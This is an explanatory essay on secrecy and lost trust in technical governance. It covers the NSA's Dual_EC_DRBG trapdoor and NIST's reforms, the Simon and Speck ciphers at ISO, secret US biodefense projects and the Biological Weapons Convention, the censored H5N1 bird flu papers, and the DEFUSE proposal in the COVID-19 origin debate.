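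*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report from NIST's advisory Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that presents the findings of a panel of outside experts, describes how the NSA's constants stayed in the standard. In 2005, members of an industry committee that was drafting a parallel standard with NIST's participation learned that the constants could conceal a trapdoor. The NSA answered that it had generated them in a secure, classified way, and asked to keep them so that existing devices could receive NIST certification. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the panel, thought this a very weak argument, because two devices can communicate without using the same generator. NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own constants, but it advised them not to, and it certified only products that included the NSA's constants.

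NIST also did not act on a second warning. In 2006 researchers showed that the generator's output was biased. NIST could have fixed this by releasing fewer bits at a time, which would also have made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this and published the standard without it in June 2006.

### The warning of 2007 and the reports of 2013

In August 2007 the Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described the possible trapdoor in a short talk at a cryptography conference. The security expert Bruce Schneier then advised readers of *Wired* never to use the method. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would, and that it would keep the method in the standard.

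From then on the trapdoor was at most a shallow secret, because specialists knew what the constants might conceal but not whether the NSA held d. The deep secret was that the NSA had an organized program to weaken commercial encryption. *The New York Times*, ProPublica and *The Guardian* revealed it on September 5, 2013. The *Times* reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw. Within a week, NIST advised against using the method and reopened the standard for comment. It removed the method from a new draft in April 2014 and issued the final revision in June 2015. The NSA has never confirmed that it holds d, but Ronald Rivest, an MIT cryptographer and another member of the panel, thought the standard almost certainly contained a back door.

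More than 50 NIST-certified products included Dual_EC_DRBG, although most of them probably used another generator in practice. The important exception was BSAFE, a toolkit from RSA Security that used Dual_EC_DRBG by default. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

Bernstein and colleagues worked with other researchers to test what an eavesdropper could do. They replaced the constants in several toolkits with a pair whose secret value d they knew. Using a cluster of 16 processors, they recovered the generator's state from a connection made with one version of BSAFE in under three seconds, and with another in about an hour.

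### Why the civilian agency lost trust

Rivest judged that the harm to users might be small because few had used the method, but that the harm to NIST's credibility was considerable. This may seem unfair, since the NSA had hidden the weakness from NIST too. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel, concluded that NIST had believed in good faith that there was no trapdoor.

Users had relied on NIST to check the NSA's work for them, a form of delegated oversight, but NIST had not done the checking. At the time it had no specialist in elliptic curves. NIST staff told the panel that they had asked themselves, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" They should have asked whether a standard ought to include any method that could have one, because that question can be answered from the mathematics without relying on the NSA's honesty.

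NIST also had trouble proving its innocence. Its records were informal and incomplete, the NSA had to review its correspondence with NIST before the panel could see it, and no one from the NSA attended the panel's main meeting. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent but he had too little information to say whether it had been complicit. NIST later published emails, presentations and meeting notes from the standard's development.

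Doubt spread to standards with no known fault. The NSA had also chosen the starting values, or seeds, for a set of elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures. Felten explained that if one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the agency could have tried about a million seeds until it found such a curve. There was no evidence that it had, but NIST could not say how many seeds the NSA had tried.

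In the 1970s, the NSA made unexplained changes to the tables inside the Data Encryption Standard, an early government cipher, and pressed for a shorter key. Critics were suspicious of both. The shorter key did weaken the cipher, but researchers eventually found that the new tables protected it against an attack they hadn't known about when the changes were made. While the NSA kept its reasons secret, outsiders had trouble telling the helpful change from the harmful one.

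### The review and the reforms

In July 2014 NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology told the agency to hire more cryptographers, document its decisions and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. Rivest went further and proposed that NIST ask the NSA for full disclosure about every existing standard. If the NSA refused, he said, NIST should treat any standard with significant NSA input as tainted unless it came with a mathematical proof of security.

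In its reply, NIST (2015) promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law clearly forbade it. It created an appeals process, set out steps for reviewing and retiring old standards, and said it would hold open competitions where experts had not agreed on the best method. It put another $6 million into its cryptographic work and began to revise its agreement with the NSA. The reply did not mention Rivest's proposal.

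These reforms open up how standards are made without requiring the NSA to reveal how it intercepts communications. They would have exposed the agency's role in Dual_EC_DRBG and its refusal to explain the constants, but they would not expose a flaw that the NSA noticed in someone else's design and chose not to mention.

### Simon and Speck

The NSA also lost trust at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national standards bodies agree on global standards. In 2014 the American delegation proposed Simon and Speck, two NSA ciphers for devices with little computing power. Nobody had broken either cipher, but *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) reported that more than a dozen of the experts involved feared that the NSA could, and that some traced their distrust to Dual_EC_DRBG. "I don't trust the designers," said the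 Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers but said that trust in American government participants was "now non-existent".

The delegates also had technical objections. The NSA published the ciphers in 2013 but did not describe its security analysis until 2017, and then mostly cited other people's work. Its staff refused to say whether the agency knew of unpublished attacks. Delegates would have questioned any designer about missing analysis, so distrust was only part of the reason for their opposition, but it explains why they would not take the NSA's word instead.

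The first vote of national bodies in 2017 was 15 to 8 in favor, just short of the required two-thirds. The NSA dropped the smaller versions of Simon and Speck and narrowly won the next vote, but support then slipped again. In April 2018 the working group voted 8 to 4, with four abstentions, to cancel the project, but said it was not judging the ciphers' security. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* records that ISO published separate standards in November 2018 for using the ciphers in radio identification tags. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, confirmed the standard for Simon in April 2024.

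### The case for hidden access

The best defense of the NSA is that it cannot gather intelligence if every target's encryption is sound. On this view, a weakness that only the NSA can exploit is acceptable because it exposes nobody to criminals or foreign spies. Dual_EC_DRBG seems to fit this description better than most weaknesses, since the attack fails without the secret number d. Rivest thought the NSA had designed Dual_EC_DRBG to leak users' keys to the agency and no one else.

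Felten replied that none of the suspected trapdoors in NIST's standards was that exclusive. The safety of everyone who used Dual_EC_DRBG depended on the NSA keeping the number d secret indefinitely, and one contractor had just taken a huge number of the agency's documents.

An intruder later exploited the same design without needing the NSA's number. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks disclosed that it had found unauthorized code in the software of its virtual private network (VPN) routers, which encrypt traffic between sites. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reports that one of the changes replaced a Dual_EC constant, which enabled an eavesdropper to decrypt the traffic. Juniper had been using its own constant instead of the NSA's, and the intruder substituted another. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's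 investigation blamed hackers linked to the Chinese government. An intruder who could alter Juniper's code might have planted some other weakness, so the standard was not the only cause. But it supplied a trapdoor that an intruder could take over just by changing a constant, which is hard to notice.

Rivest also objected on political grounds. In the 1990s the government openly proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys federal agencies would hold for court-ordered wiretaps, but strong opposition defeated it. Rivest argued that if the government wants this kind of access, it must win approval through democratic politics, which he thought it probably never would. The NSA appears to have used Dual_EC_DRBG to gain such access secretly after the public had rejected it.

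If the NSA had disclosed the trapdoor, it would have lost whatever intelligence the trapdoor produced, and it has never said how much that was. It could still have admitted to a general policy of exploiting flaws in its targets' equipment without saying which flaws. The number d was an operational detail, but the policy of weakening standards that Americans also relied on was a secret rule. In December 2013 a review group appointed by Obama recommended that the government support encryption standards and not undermine them.

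### The post-quantum competition

NIST's largest attempt to repair trust has been its competition for post-quantum encryption methods, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Such computers could break the elliptic-curve methods now in use. NIST called for designs in 2016 and accepted 69 from researchers around the world, who published their reasoning and spent years trying to break one another's designs. In August 2024 NIST issued the first three standards. A mostly European team designed the main one, ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a key.

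Adoption has been fast. Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled used post-quantum encryption. This is good evidence that others still follow NIST's standards, but weaker evidence that they trust NIST. Browsers usually combine ML-KEM with an older method, X25519, so that an attacker must break both. The main reason is that the mathematics of ML-KEM is newer, but the combination also protects users if ML-KEM has a hidden flaw. X25519 uses a curve that Bernstein designed independently of NIST and the NSA, and NIST did not add that curve to its recommendations until 2023.

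Some cryptographers remain openly suspicious. Bernstein, who had helped design rival entries, sued NIST in 2022 for records of the NSA's part in the competition. In 2025 he fought a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet protocols, to standardize the use of ML-KEM without an older method alongside it, and accused the NSA of pushing for it. China began choosing its own post-quantum methods the same year, although it had preferred its own ciphers long before 2013.

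NIST has regained most of its influence, but many cryptographers who took its word before 2013 no longer do. They accept ML-KEM largely because hundreds of outsiders have tried to break it.

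## Secret American biodefense projects revealed in 2001

On September 4, 2001, *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a model germ bomb and a small germ factory, and planned to recreate a more dangerous form of anthrax. The agencies said all this work was defensive. It probably was, but other governments had only the agencies' word for it. Governments cannot test a biological laboratory's purpose the way cryptographers can test an encryption standard written by people they distrust, because preparing to defend against germ weapons involves much of the same work as preparing to use them.

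### What the treaty forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The first part of Article I bars members from making or keeping germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A member may therefore keep a small sample to test a vaccine, but not a stockpile to fill bombs. The second part bars weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use germs or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

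The treaty does not mention research. The arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg recounts in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that a 1969 British draft would have banned research aimed at producing germ weapons. American and Soviet diplomats left the word "research" out of the final text. They also did not create an inspectorate. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and Russia both have a veto.

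In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, and in 1991 they extended the declarations to cover national biodefense programs. These declarations, known as confidence-building measures, are voluntary in practice, since nobody checks them and a country that sends none faces no penalty.

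### The three projects

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) described projects run by three agencies. The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997, after hearing that at least one country was trying to buy small Soviet-designed germ bombs. The agency failed to obtain one, so a contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, built a replica without a fuse and tested how well it would spread its contents. In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency assembled a germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment, to learn whether terrorists could do the same and whether anyone would notice. Both projects used harmless substitutes for dangerous germs.

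The Defense Intelligence Agency ran Project Jefferson. In 1997, Russian scientists had reported making a modified anthrax strain that overcame Russia's vaccine in hamsters. The United States asked for a sample, which Russia promised but did not deliver. The agency then planned to recreate the strain and test American soldiers' vaccine against it. It had not done so when the article appeared, but the Pentagon gave the plan final approval the following month.

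The projects were secret even from much of the government. The White House learned of Clear Vision only after it had begun, and the Pentagon never told the White House about Bacchus. Former officials told the *Times* that nobody had briefed President Bill Clinton on any of the work. Jefferson was less secret than the other two. Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, said in the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001) that the government had never classified the project's existence, only its details.

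None of the three projects appeared in the yearly American declarations. According to Leitenberg, the United States had been declaring only Defense Department work, and not all of that. It had an excuse, since the declaration form covers only facilities that devote "a substantial proportion" of their resources to biodefense, but Leitenberg concluded that the projects met the criteria for declaration.

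### The rejected inspection protocol

The treaty's members had spent six years negotiating a protocol to add inspections. A compromise text of April 2001 would have required members to declare their biodefense facilities, according to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* in Issues in Science and Technology. Under it, inspectors could probably have visited the Battelle laboratory in Ohio that was due to make the modified anthrax. The United States rejected the text on July 25. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, noted that officials had known since May that the *Times* was preparing its article.

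Administration officials told the *Times* that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. When a reporter asked Clarke whether the two were related, she said "Absolutely not", but in the same answer she listed the exposure of American biodefense capabilities among the objections to the protocol. The administration also doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared that they would reveal companies' trade secrets. It might well have rejected the protocol even with no secret projects to protect.

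At a review conference that autumn, the United States offered nine alternative measures, by the Acronym Institute's count, and then proposed ending the negotiations. The conference ended without agreement, and members did not put verification back on their agenda until 2022. To the extent that secrecy contributed to this, it was the most serious harm from the projects, and it occurred before the public knew about them.

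### Whether the projects were legal

Jefferson fits the treaty's wording fairly well, because testing a vaccine is a protective purpose and requires little anthrax. But Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001) quotes a senior Russian official, Alexander Gorbovsky, as saying that developing a new strain would violate the ban. Russian scientists had created this strain first, so by his argument they would have violated the ban too. Bacchus raised fewer questions because the factory produced no dangerous germs.

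Clear Vision is the hardest case. In *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004), the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker set out the critics' argument that only the first part of Article I makes an exception for protective purposes. They read the ban on munitions as unconditional, so a defensive purpose cannot justify collecting the parts of a weapon. A State Department official made the same argument inside the government, but CIA and White House lawyers replied that the work was legal because its purpose was defensive.

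The treaty's text gives the lawyers some support, since it bans equipment designed for hostile purposes and the CIA built its replica to take measurements. But the Soviet engineers whose design the CIA copied had meant to make a weapon. Experts outside the government were also divided. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the official reading a "gross misrepresentation" of the treaty. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated it, told the *Times* that the projects were "foolish, but not illegal."

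The lawyers' interpretation was close to a secret rule. Unlike the measurements from the bomb tests, which were operational detail, the view that a country may build a partial germ bomb for defense affected every member of the treaty, because any of them could claim the same right. White House guidelines from 1975 allowed studies of American vulnerability to germ weapons but, as Tucker reads them, did not permit the creation of new germs or weapon techniques. He says the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies went beyond those limits in the late 1990s without telling Congress about the change, although the CIA maintained that it had briefed the oversight committees on its work.

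### Why secret defense looks like offense

Tucker's main objection was political. A rival cannot observe a country's intentions, so it prepares for what that country's laboratories could do. One country's defensive research can therefore frighten others into similar work, which in turn frightens the first country. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, and Tucker argued that classification makes it worse.

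Governments treat secrecy as a possible sign of a weapons program. Leitenberg found that a Russian intelligence list published in 1993 includes secret research programs and secret military medical facilities among the signs of a germ weapons program. American lists from the same period include military funding, heavy security and a lack of scientific publications. Several of these signs would fit an American biodefense laboratory. Calling a program defensive offers little reassurance, because the Soviet Union and Iraq had both described large weapons programs that way.

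Officials defended secrecy by arguing that the country had to study new weapons before an enemy used them, and that publicity would show enemies where its defenses were weak. If the modified anthrax had defeated the American vaccine, publishing that result would have been reckless. Barbara Rosenberg, a biologist who led a group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, wrote in *Who's Afraid of a Germ Warfare Treaty?* (Rosenberg and Leitenberg, 2001) that no defensive measures could protect civilian populations. That claim was too sweeping. Within weeks, doctors were giving antibiotics to thousands of people who might have inhaled anthrax from contaminated mail, and none of them are known to have developed the disease.

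Officials had a weaker case for concealing that the projects existed. At the Pentagon briefing, reporters repeatedly asked Clarke whether the disclosures had harmed the United States. She replied that she did not think the level of detail revealed had "done any harm to the program." She had just explained Jefferson's purpose and why the Pentagon wanted the Russian strain. Tucker proposed that the United States list all its biodefense projects, including classified ones, while leaving out technical details that could help an attacker. Clarke's answers suggest such a list would have done little harm.

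The critics still wanted some information kept secret. Leitenberg was appalled that the government had for years sold declassified reports from its old weapons program, some of which explained how to produce dangerous germs. The government withdrew many of these reports in 2002.

Openness does not prevent misreading either. In June 2001 a German campaign group, the Sunshine Project, accused the German military of crossing into offensive work because one of its bacterial strains resisted antibiotics. The strain had come from a Swedish laboratory that used the resistance genes as ordinary research markers. Leitenberg could show the accusation was wrong because he could find out where the strain came from and why it carried the genes. Outsiders could not check Clear Vision in this way while it was secret.

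### How other governments reacted

Foreign governments said little. Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, reported that European states, which had supported the protocol, stayed silent in public. One unnamed European official told him that the projects would help other countries pass off their own work as "legitimate biodefense". At talks in Geneva, Germany and Australia defended the American program, and only Iran and China criticized it, both mildly.

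This is weak evidence that the secrecy was harmless, because the September 11 attacks came a week after the article. Allies privately told the Acronym Institute that they were angry and would have protested openly if not for their sympathy for the United States. Leonard gave Brugger a different explanation, which was that arguable treaty violations seldom become big issues unless some government takes them up for unrelated reasons.

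Tucker thought the omissions had damaged American credibility, particularly because the United States had presented its declarations as a model for others. If Iran had run the same projects in secret, he argued, Washington would almost certainly have accused it of breaking the treaty. This is plausible, since in 2002 John Bolton, a senior State Department official, accused Cuba of at least a limited offensive research effort without publishing any evidence.

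Tucker also feared a new biological arms race. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* goes further and concludes that threat-assessment projects make biological attacks more likely, because they weaken the international norm against spreading disease deliberately. Both predictions are hard to test. No government is known to have started a weapons program in response to the three projects, but one that had would probably keep it secret.

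### Fort Detrick and the anthrax letters

Soon after September 11, someone mailed anthrax to journalists and two senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The FBI traced the anthrax to the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine scientist there, had sent the letters. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, although the FBI also relied on other evidence.

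The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, argued that the case tied the U.S. biodefense program to the country's deadliest biological attack. This is a serious argument against giving more people access to dangerous germs, but it has little bearing on secrecy, because the Army laboratory was well known and the United States declared it every year. During the investigation, however, the public learned that the Army had been making anthrax in Utah to test its defenses, which few outsiders had known.

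The attacks persuaded the government to do more secret research. The budget for civilian biodefense rose from $414 million in 2001 to a requested $7.6 billion for 2005. Part of the money went to a new National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick, where scientists would study how terrorists might make germs more dangerous. Gerald Parker, an official responsible for the program, said it would not enhance germs merely to see what happened, but might have to recreate a threat if "validated" information showed that someone else had enhanced a germ.

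Leitenberg, Leonard and Richard Spertzel, a former UN weapons inspector, warned in 2004 that the center's plans could lead the United States into offensive work. Outsiders had little means of checking, because each agency reviewed its own compliance with the treaty and the government's new biosecurity advisory board, which later handled disputes over publishing virus research, had no authority over classified projects. Tucker wanted an interagency board to review all such work, and regular reports to the intelligence committees in Congress.

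### Accusations about US-funded laboratories

Earlier American germ research had given people reason for suspicion. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Army studied how a germ attack would spread by releasing bacteria it believed harmless over San Francisco, in the New York subway and elsewhere, without asking the residents. Newspapers uncovered the tests in 1976, and the next year the Army told the Senate that it had carried out 239 open-air tests.

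Russia has since accused the United States of running germ weapons laboratories in former Soviet countries. It made this claim about a research center in Georgia in 2018, and about laboratories in Ukraine when it invaded in 2022. The Pentagon does fund laboratories in both countries, under a program that began by securing old Soviet weapons materials and now also helps detect disease outbreaks. Russia took its complaint about Ukraine to the Security Council in November 2022, but only China joined it in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and ten members abstained. UN officials said they knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine.

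The secrecy exposed in 2001 may not explain these accusations, since similar ones were made decades earlier. The Soviet Union, China and North Korea accused the United States of germ warfare in Korea in 1952, and Fidel Castro suggested in 1964 that the United States had attacked Cuba with germs. In the 1980s, Soviet intelligence spread the story that scientists at Fort Detrick had created AIDS. Leitenberg adds that East Germany accused West Germany of having a germ weapons program in 1968, when West Germany almost certainly had none.

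The laboratories in Ukraine were not secret either. The United States and Ukraine had signed a public agreement about them in 2005, and American officials had described the work openly. When the diplomat Victoria Nuland told the Senate in March 2022 that Ukraine had "biological research facilities", Russia presented her statement as a confession. Fuller American declarations would probably not have silenced Russia, but the incomplete ones gave it a true example of undeclared work to cite and made American assurances less convincing to countries that had not taken a side.

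### Declarations in 2025 and 2026

More countries now send declarations. *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer than half of the treaty's members did so in any given year before 2021. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counted 113 declarations in 2024 and 101 by mid-August 2025, from the treaty's 189 members. The United States has published its own since 2010. But nobody has the job of analyzing the declarations, and the members have not changed the forms since 2011. Russia has proposed that countries also declare the military biomedical work they carry out abroad, which would cover the laboratories it accuses.

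A working group has been discussing improvements since 2023. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the treaty's members could not agree even on a program of work. In February 2026, the group was still divided over whether its report should list the proposed changes. In August it provisionally agreed on a text meant to balance changes to the declarations with voluntary measures, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Delegates have now provisionally accepted most of the draft report, and the group's last session, from December 7 to 11, 2026, is meant to settle the small part that remains. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding."

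## Censored bird flu papers and closed review of risky virus research

University scientists also do research that could help someone start an epidemic, and they normally publish it. Since 2011, American officials have tried to keep from the public both the dangerous details that would let a reader repeat an experiment and the procedure by which the government decides which experiments to fund. Censoring the details did little damage to trust in the government, although it proved impractical. Keeping the procedure secret protected much less, and it left officials in a weak position when the COVID-19 pandemic led people to ask what they had approved.

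### The request to remove details

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and does not spread easily among them. By early 2012, about 60% of people known to have caught it had died, although mild cases often go uncounted. In 2011 two teams produced versions of the virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for humans in flu studies. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They wanted to know whether bird flu could evolve to spread among mammals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both studies, and the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

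The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review the papers before publication. The board unanimously advised the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) made the request public on December 20. It called the recommendations non-binding and promised a secure system for giving the details to people with a legitimate need for them. The public could therefore see what kind of information the government wanted to withhold and why, which was close to Thompson's idea of being open about the fact of secrecy.

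### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea, because someone who learns that a thing is possible may try to do it. Bostrom also pointed out that drawing attention to already available information can create a risk.

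The board wanted the journals to publish the idea but withhold the data. Its members defended this choice in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences, but thought that a virus as lethal as H5N1 and as contagious as ordinary flu could cause a catastrophe. They argued that health officials needed to know such a virus could arise, but could start preparing without instructions for making it. Publication is also irreversible, whereas the journals could always print the details later.

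One objection to censoring the papers was that the information was already out, since Fouchier had presented his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and reviewers and colleagues had read the papers. But according to a background paper for a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention (2012), Fouchier reportedly declined to name the mutations in Malta, and sharing copies with a few dozen scientists is less dangerous than publishing in a journal anyone can read. Even so, neither team had used novel methods, so a skilled virologist could probably have worked out what was missing. Censorship would mainly have hindered less capable people, who were also less likely to succeed with the full paper. The request to censor the papers made headlines around the world and probably drew more attention to the experiments than quiet publication would have.

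The stronger objection was that nobody had a way to share the details with those who needed them. In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) gathered 22 experts in Geneva, including both lead researchers, editors of the two journals and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They asked who would qualify for access, which organization would decide, and how hundreds of laboratories in different countries could keep the material confidential. They found no workable answers and concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. American export rules were a further obstacle because they restricted what scientists could send abroad, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease research center at the University of Minnesota.

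The lack of a system for sharing the withheld results could have harmed foreign cooperation. Indonesia had stopped sharing its H5N1 samples in 2007, partly because it feared it could not afford the vaccines that foreign companies would make from them. WHO's members did not agree on new terms for sharing samples until May 2011. Both teams had received virus samples through WHO's network, so withholding their results from the countries that supplied such samples could have endangered that agreement.

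Even a good system for granting access would have excluded some useful people. The virologist Vincent Racaniello argued in a post by Zimmer (2011) that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who take a fresh look at a problem. Officials could not have known to put these scientists on an access list.

### The reversal

The Geneva group favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported two dissenters, NSABB chair Paul Keim and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had funded the research. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, thought the group was likely to oppose restrictions because so many of its members were scientists. He said that how much safety is enough is a question about values that experts "who have a horse in the race" cannot answer for society.

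The NSABB met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions of both papers, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some corrections. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought that the revised papers did not enable anyone to make a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, and that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. It also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect public health. The minority thought that Fouchier's data could be misused immediately, and that existing surveillance was too slow to benefit much from it.

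Outsiders could not fully judge this change of mind because the board had met in closed session, where it saw unpublished data and received a classified briefing. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to the NIH that officials had designed the agenda to produce the outcome they wanted. But the board had published its vote and its disagreements, so readers could see what the dispute was about.

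The government accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had made him obtain an export license. No one appears to have used either paper to make a weapon, but publishing them may still have been an unreasonable risk. Flu researchers had also suspended this kind of experiment in January 2012 for a planned 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. They lost freedom to act, but more because of public alarm about the experiments than because of the attempt to censor the papers.

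### A panel without names

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for experiments that might make flu or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 under a new framework, which required a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to review the riskiest projects before the NIH paid for them. HHS published the panel's criteria, which required, for example, that the benefits justify the risks and that no safer method could answer the same question. It did not publish the names of the panel's members, their decisions or their reasons.

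The public learned of the first approvals from a journalist. In February 2019, Jocelyn Kaiser reported in *Science* that the panel had "quietly approved" two projects the previous year (summarized in KFF's *Controversial experiments that could make bird flu more risky poised to resume*). The projects belonged to Fouchier and Kawaoka. *Why The Scientific Debate Over A UW Bird Flu Study Isn't Going Away* (Cushman, 2019) reports that supporters hoped Kawaoka's work would lead to an early warning system for flu pandemics.

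In a *Washington Post* article summarized in KFF's *U.S. Government Must Be Transparent, Involve Public Discussion*, Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch doubted that anyone should do the experiments at all. They also argued that because the panel deliberated in private, outsiders could not judge whether it had weighed the risks properly. An accident with a contagious virus could kill people anywhere, so the public had a stronger claim to an explanation than it has for most research grants.

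HHS said it could not release the reviews because they contained proprietary information and details of a competition for grants. This is a fair reason to withhold parts of them, because a scientist whose plans become public may lose the work to a rival, and reviewers may speak more freely in private. But it does not justify withholding everything. The NIH publishes the names of the scientists on its ordinary grant panels while keeping their discussions confidential. In 2012 the NSABB named its members, published its vote and explained its decision about two papers it considered potentially dangerous, without revealing how to make the viruses.

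The criteria were public, but they were so broad that their meaning depended on how the panel applied them. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a possible vaccine "justifies" a small chance of a pandemic. The panel's reasoning was close to a secret rule, since it determined how much risk the government could impose on everyone else. HHS could have published a summary without the details of the experiments, which were operational.

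In January 2023 the NSABB recommended reviewing a wider range of pathogens, ending blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance, and telling the public more about how officials reached decisions. The rules the White House issued in May 2024 covered more research than the old ones but were narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave the new rules an A minus for clarity and specificity but told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that "the transparency is far from transparent", because the government still would not publish detailed information about the projects it reviewed.

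### DEFUSE and the origin of COVID-19

By then the COVID-19 pandemic had turned a debate among specialists into a national one. The disease first appeared in Wuhan, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses. The institute received some of its funding from the NIH through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit.

Nobody has established where SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, came from. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around a market that sold live wild animals, and investigators found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible animals in the same part of the market. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* adds that no previously known virus could readily have served as the starting material for SARS-CoV-2. However, nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and China has not released records that could show whether the institute held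 a closer relative of the virus. A WHO expert group concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favored an animal source, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident without those records. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence.

In 2018 EcoHealth asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for about $14 million for a project called DEFUSE. Its partners included the Wuhan institute and Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist in North Carolina. They planned to collect bat coronaviruses, alter some of them in the laboratory and look for ways to immunize bats. DARPA turned the proposal down. The public learned of it only in September 2021, when a group of online investigators called DRASTIC published a leaked copy.

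The DEFUSE proposal attracted attention because one of the planned alterations resembled a feature of SARS-CoV-2 that the virus's closest known relatives lack. The proposal shows that the scientists considered such work, but not that anyone did it. Scientists sometimes begin a project before they have funding or find the money elsewhere, but there is no public evidence that this happened here.

The leak changed how people saw the investigators more than it settled the virus's origin. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, had helped organize a February 2020 letter in *The Lancet* that condemned "conspiracy theories" about an unnatural origin. He had also served on the international team that WHO sent to China. In 2021 that team called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". He had not told the public about DEFUSE, so the leak gave readers good reason to doubt that either judgment was independent.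 Later in the month of the leak, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who chaired *The Lancet*'s COVID-19 commission, said he had disbanded its group on the origin because of members' links to EcoHealth.

Keeping a rejected proposal private is normal, since applicants may want to reuse the ideas. But from early 2020, the proposal was relevant to the question Daszak was helping to investigate. If he had disclosed it then, he would have attracted suspicion and might have lost his place on the WHO team, but he could have removed any dangerous technical details, and other scientists could have assessed the proposal before the public debate hardened.

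Other records came out gradually through lawsuits, leaks and requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained drafts of DEFUSE, as the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation reported. In one draft, Daszak told colleagues he was trying to play down the non-American part of the project so that DARPA would not count it against them.

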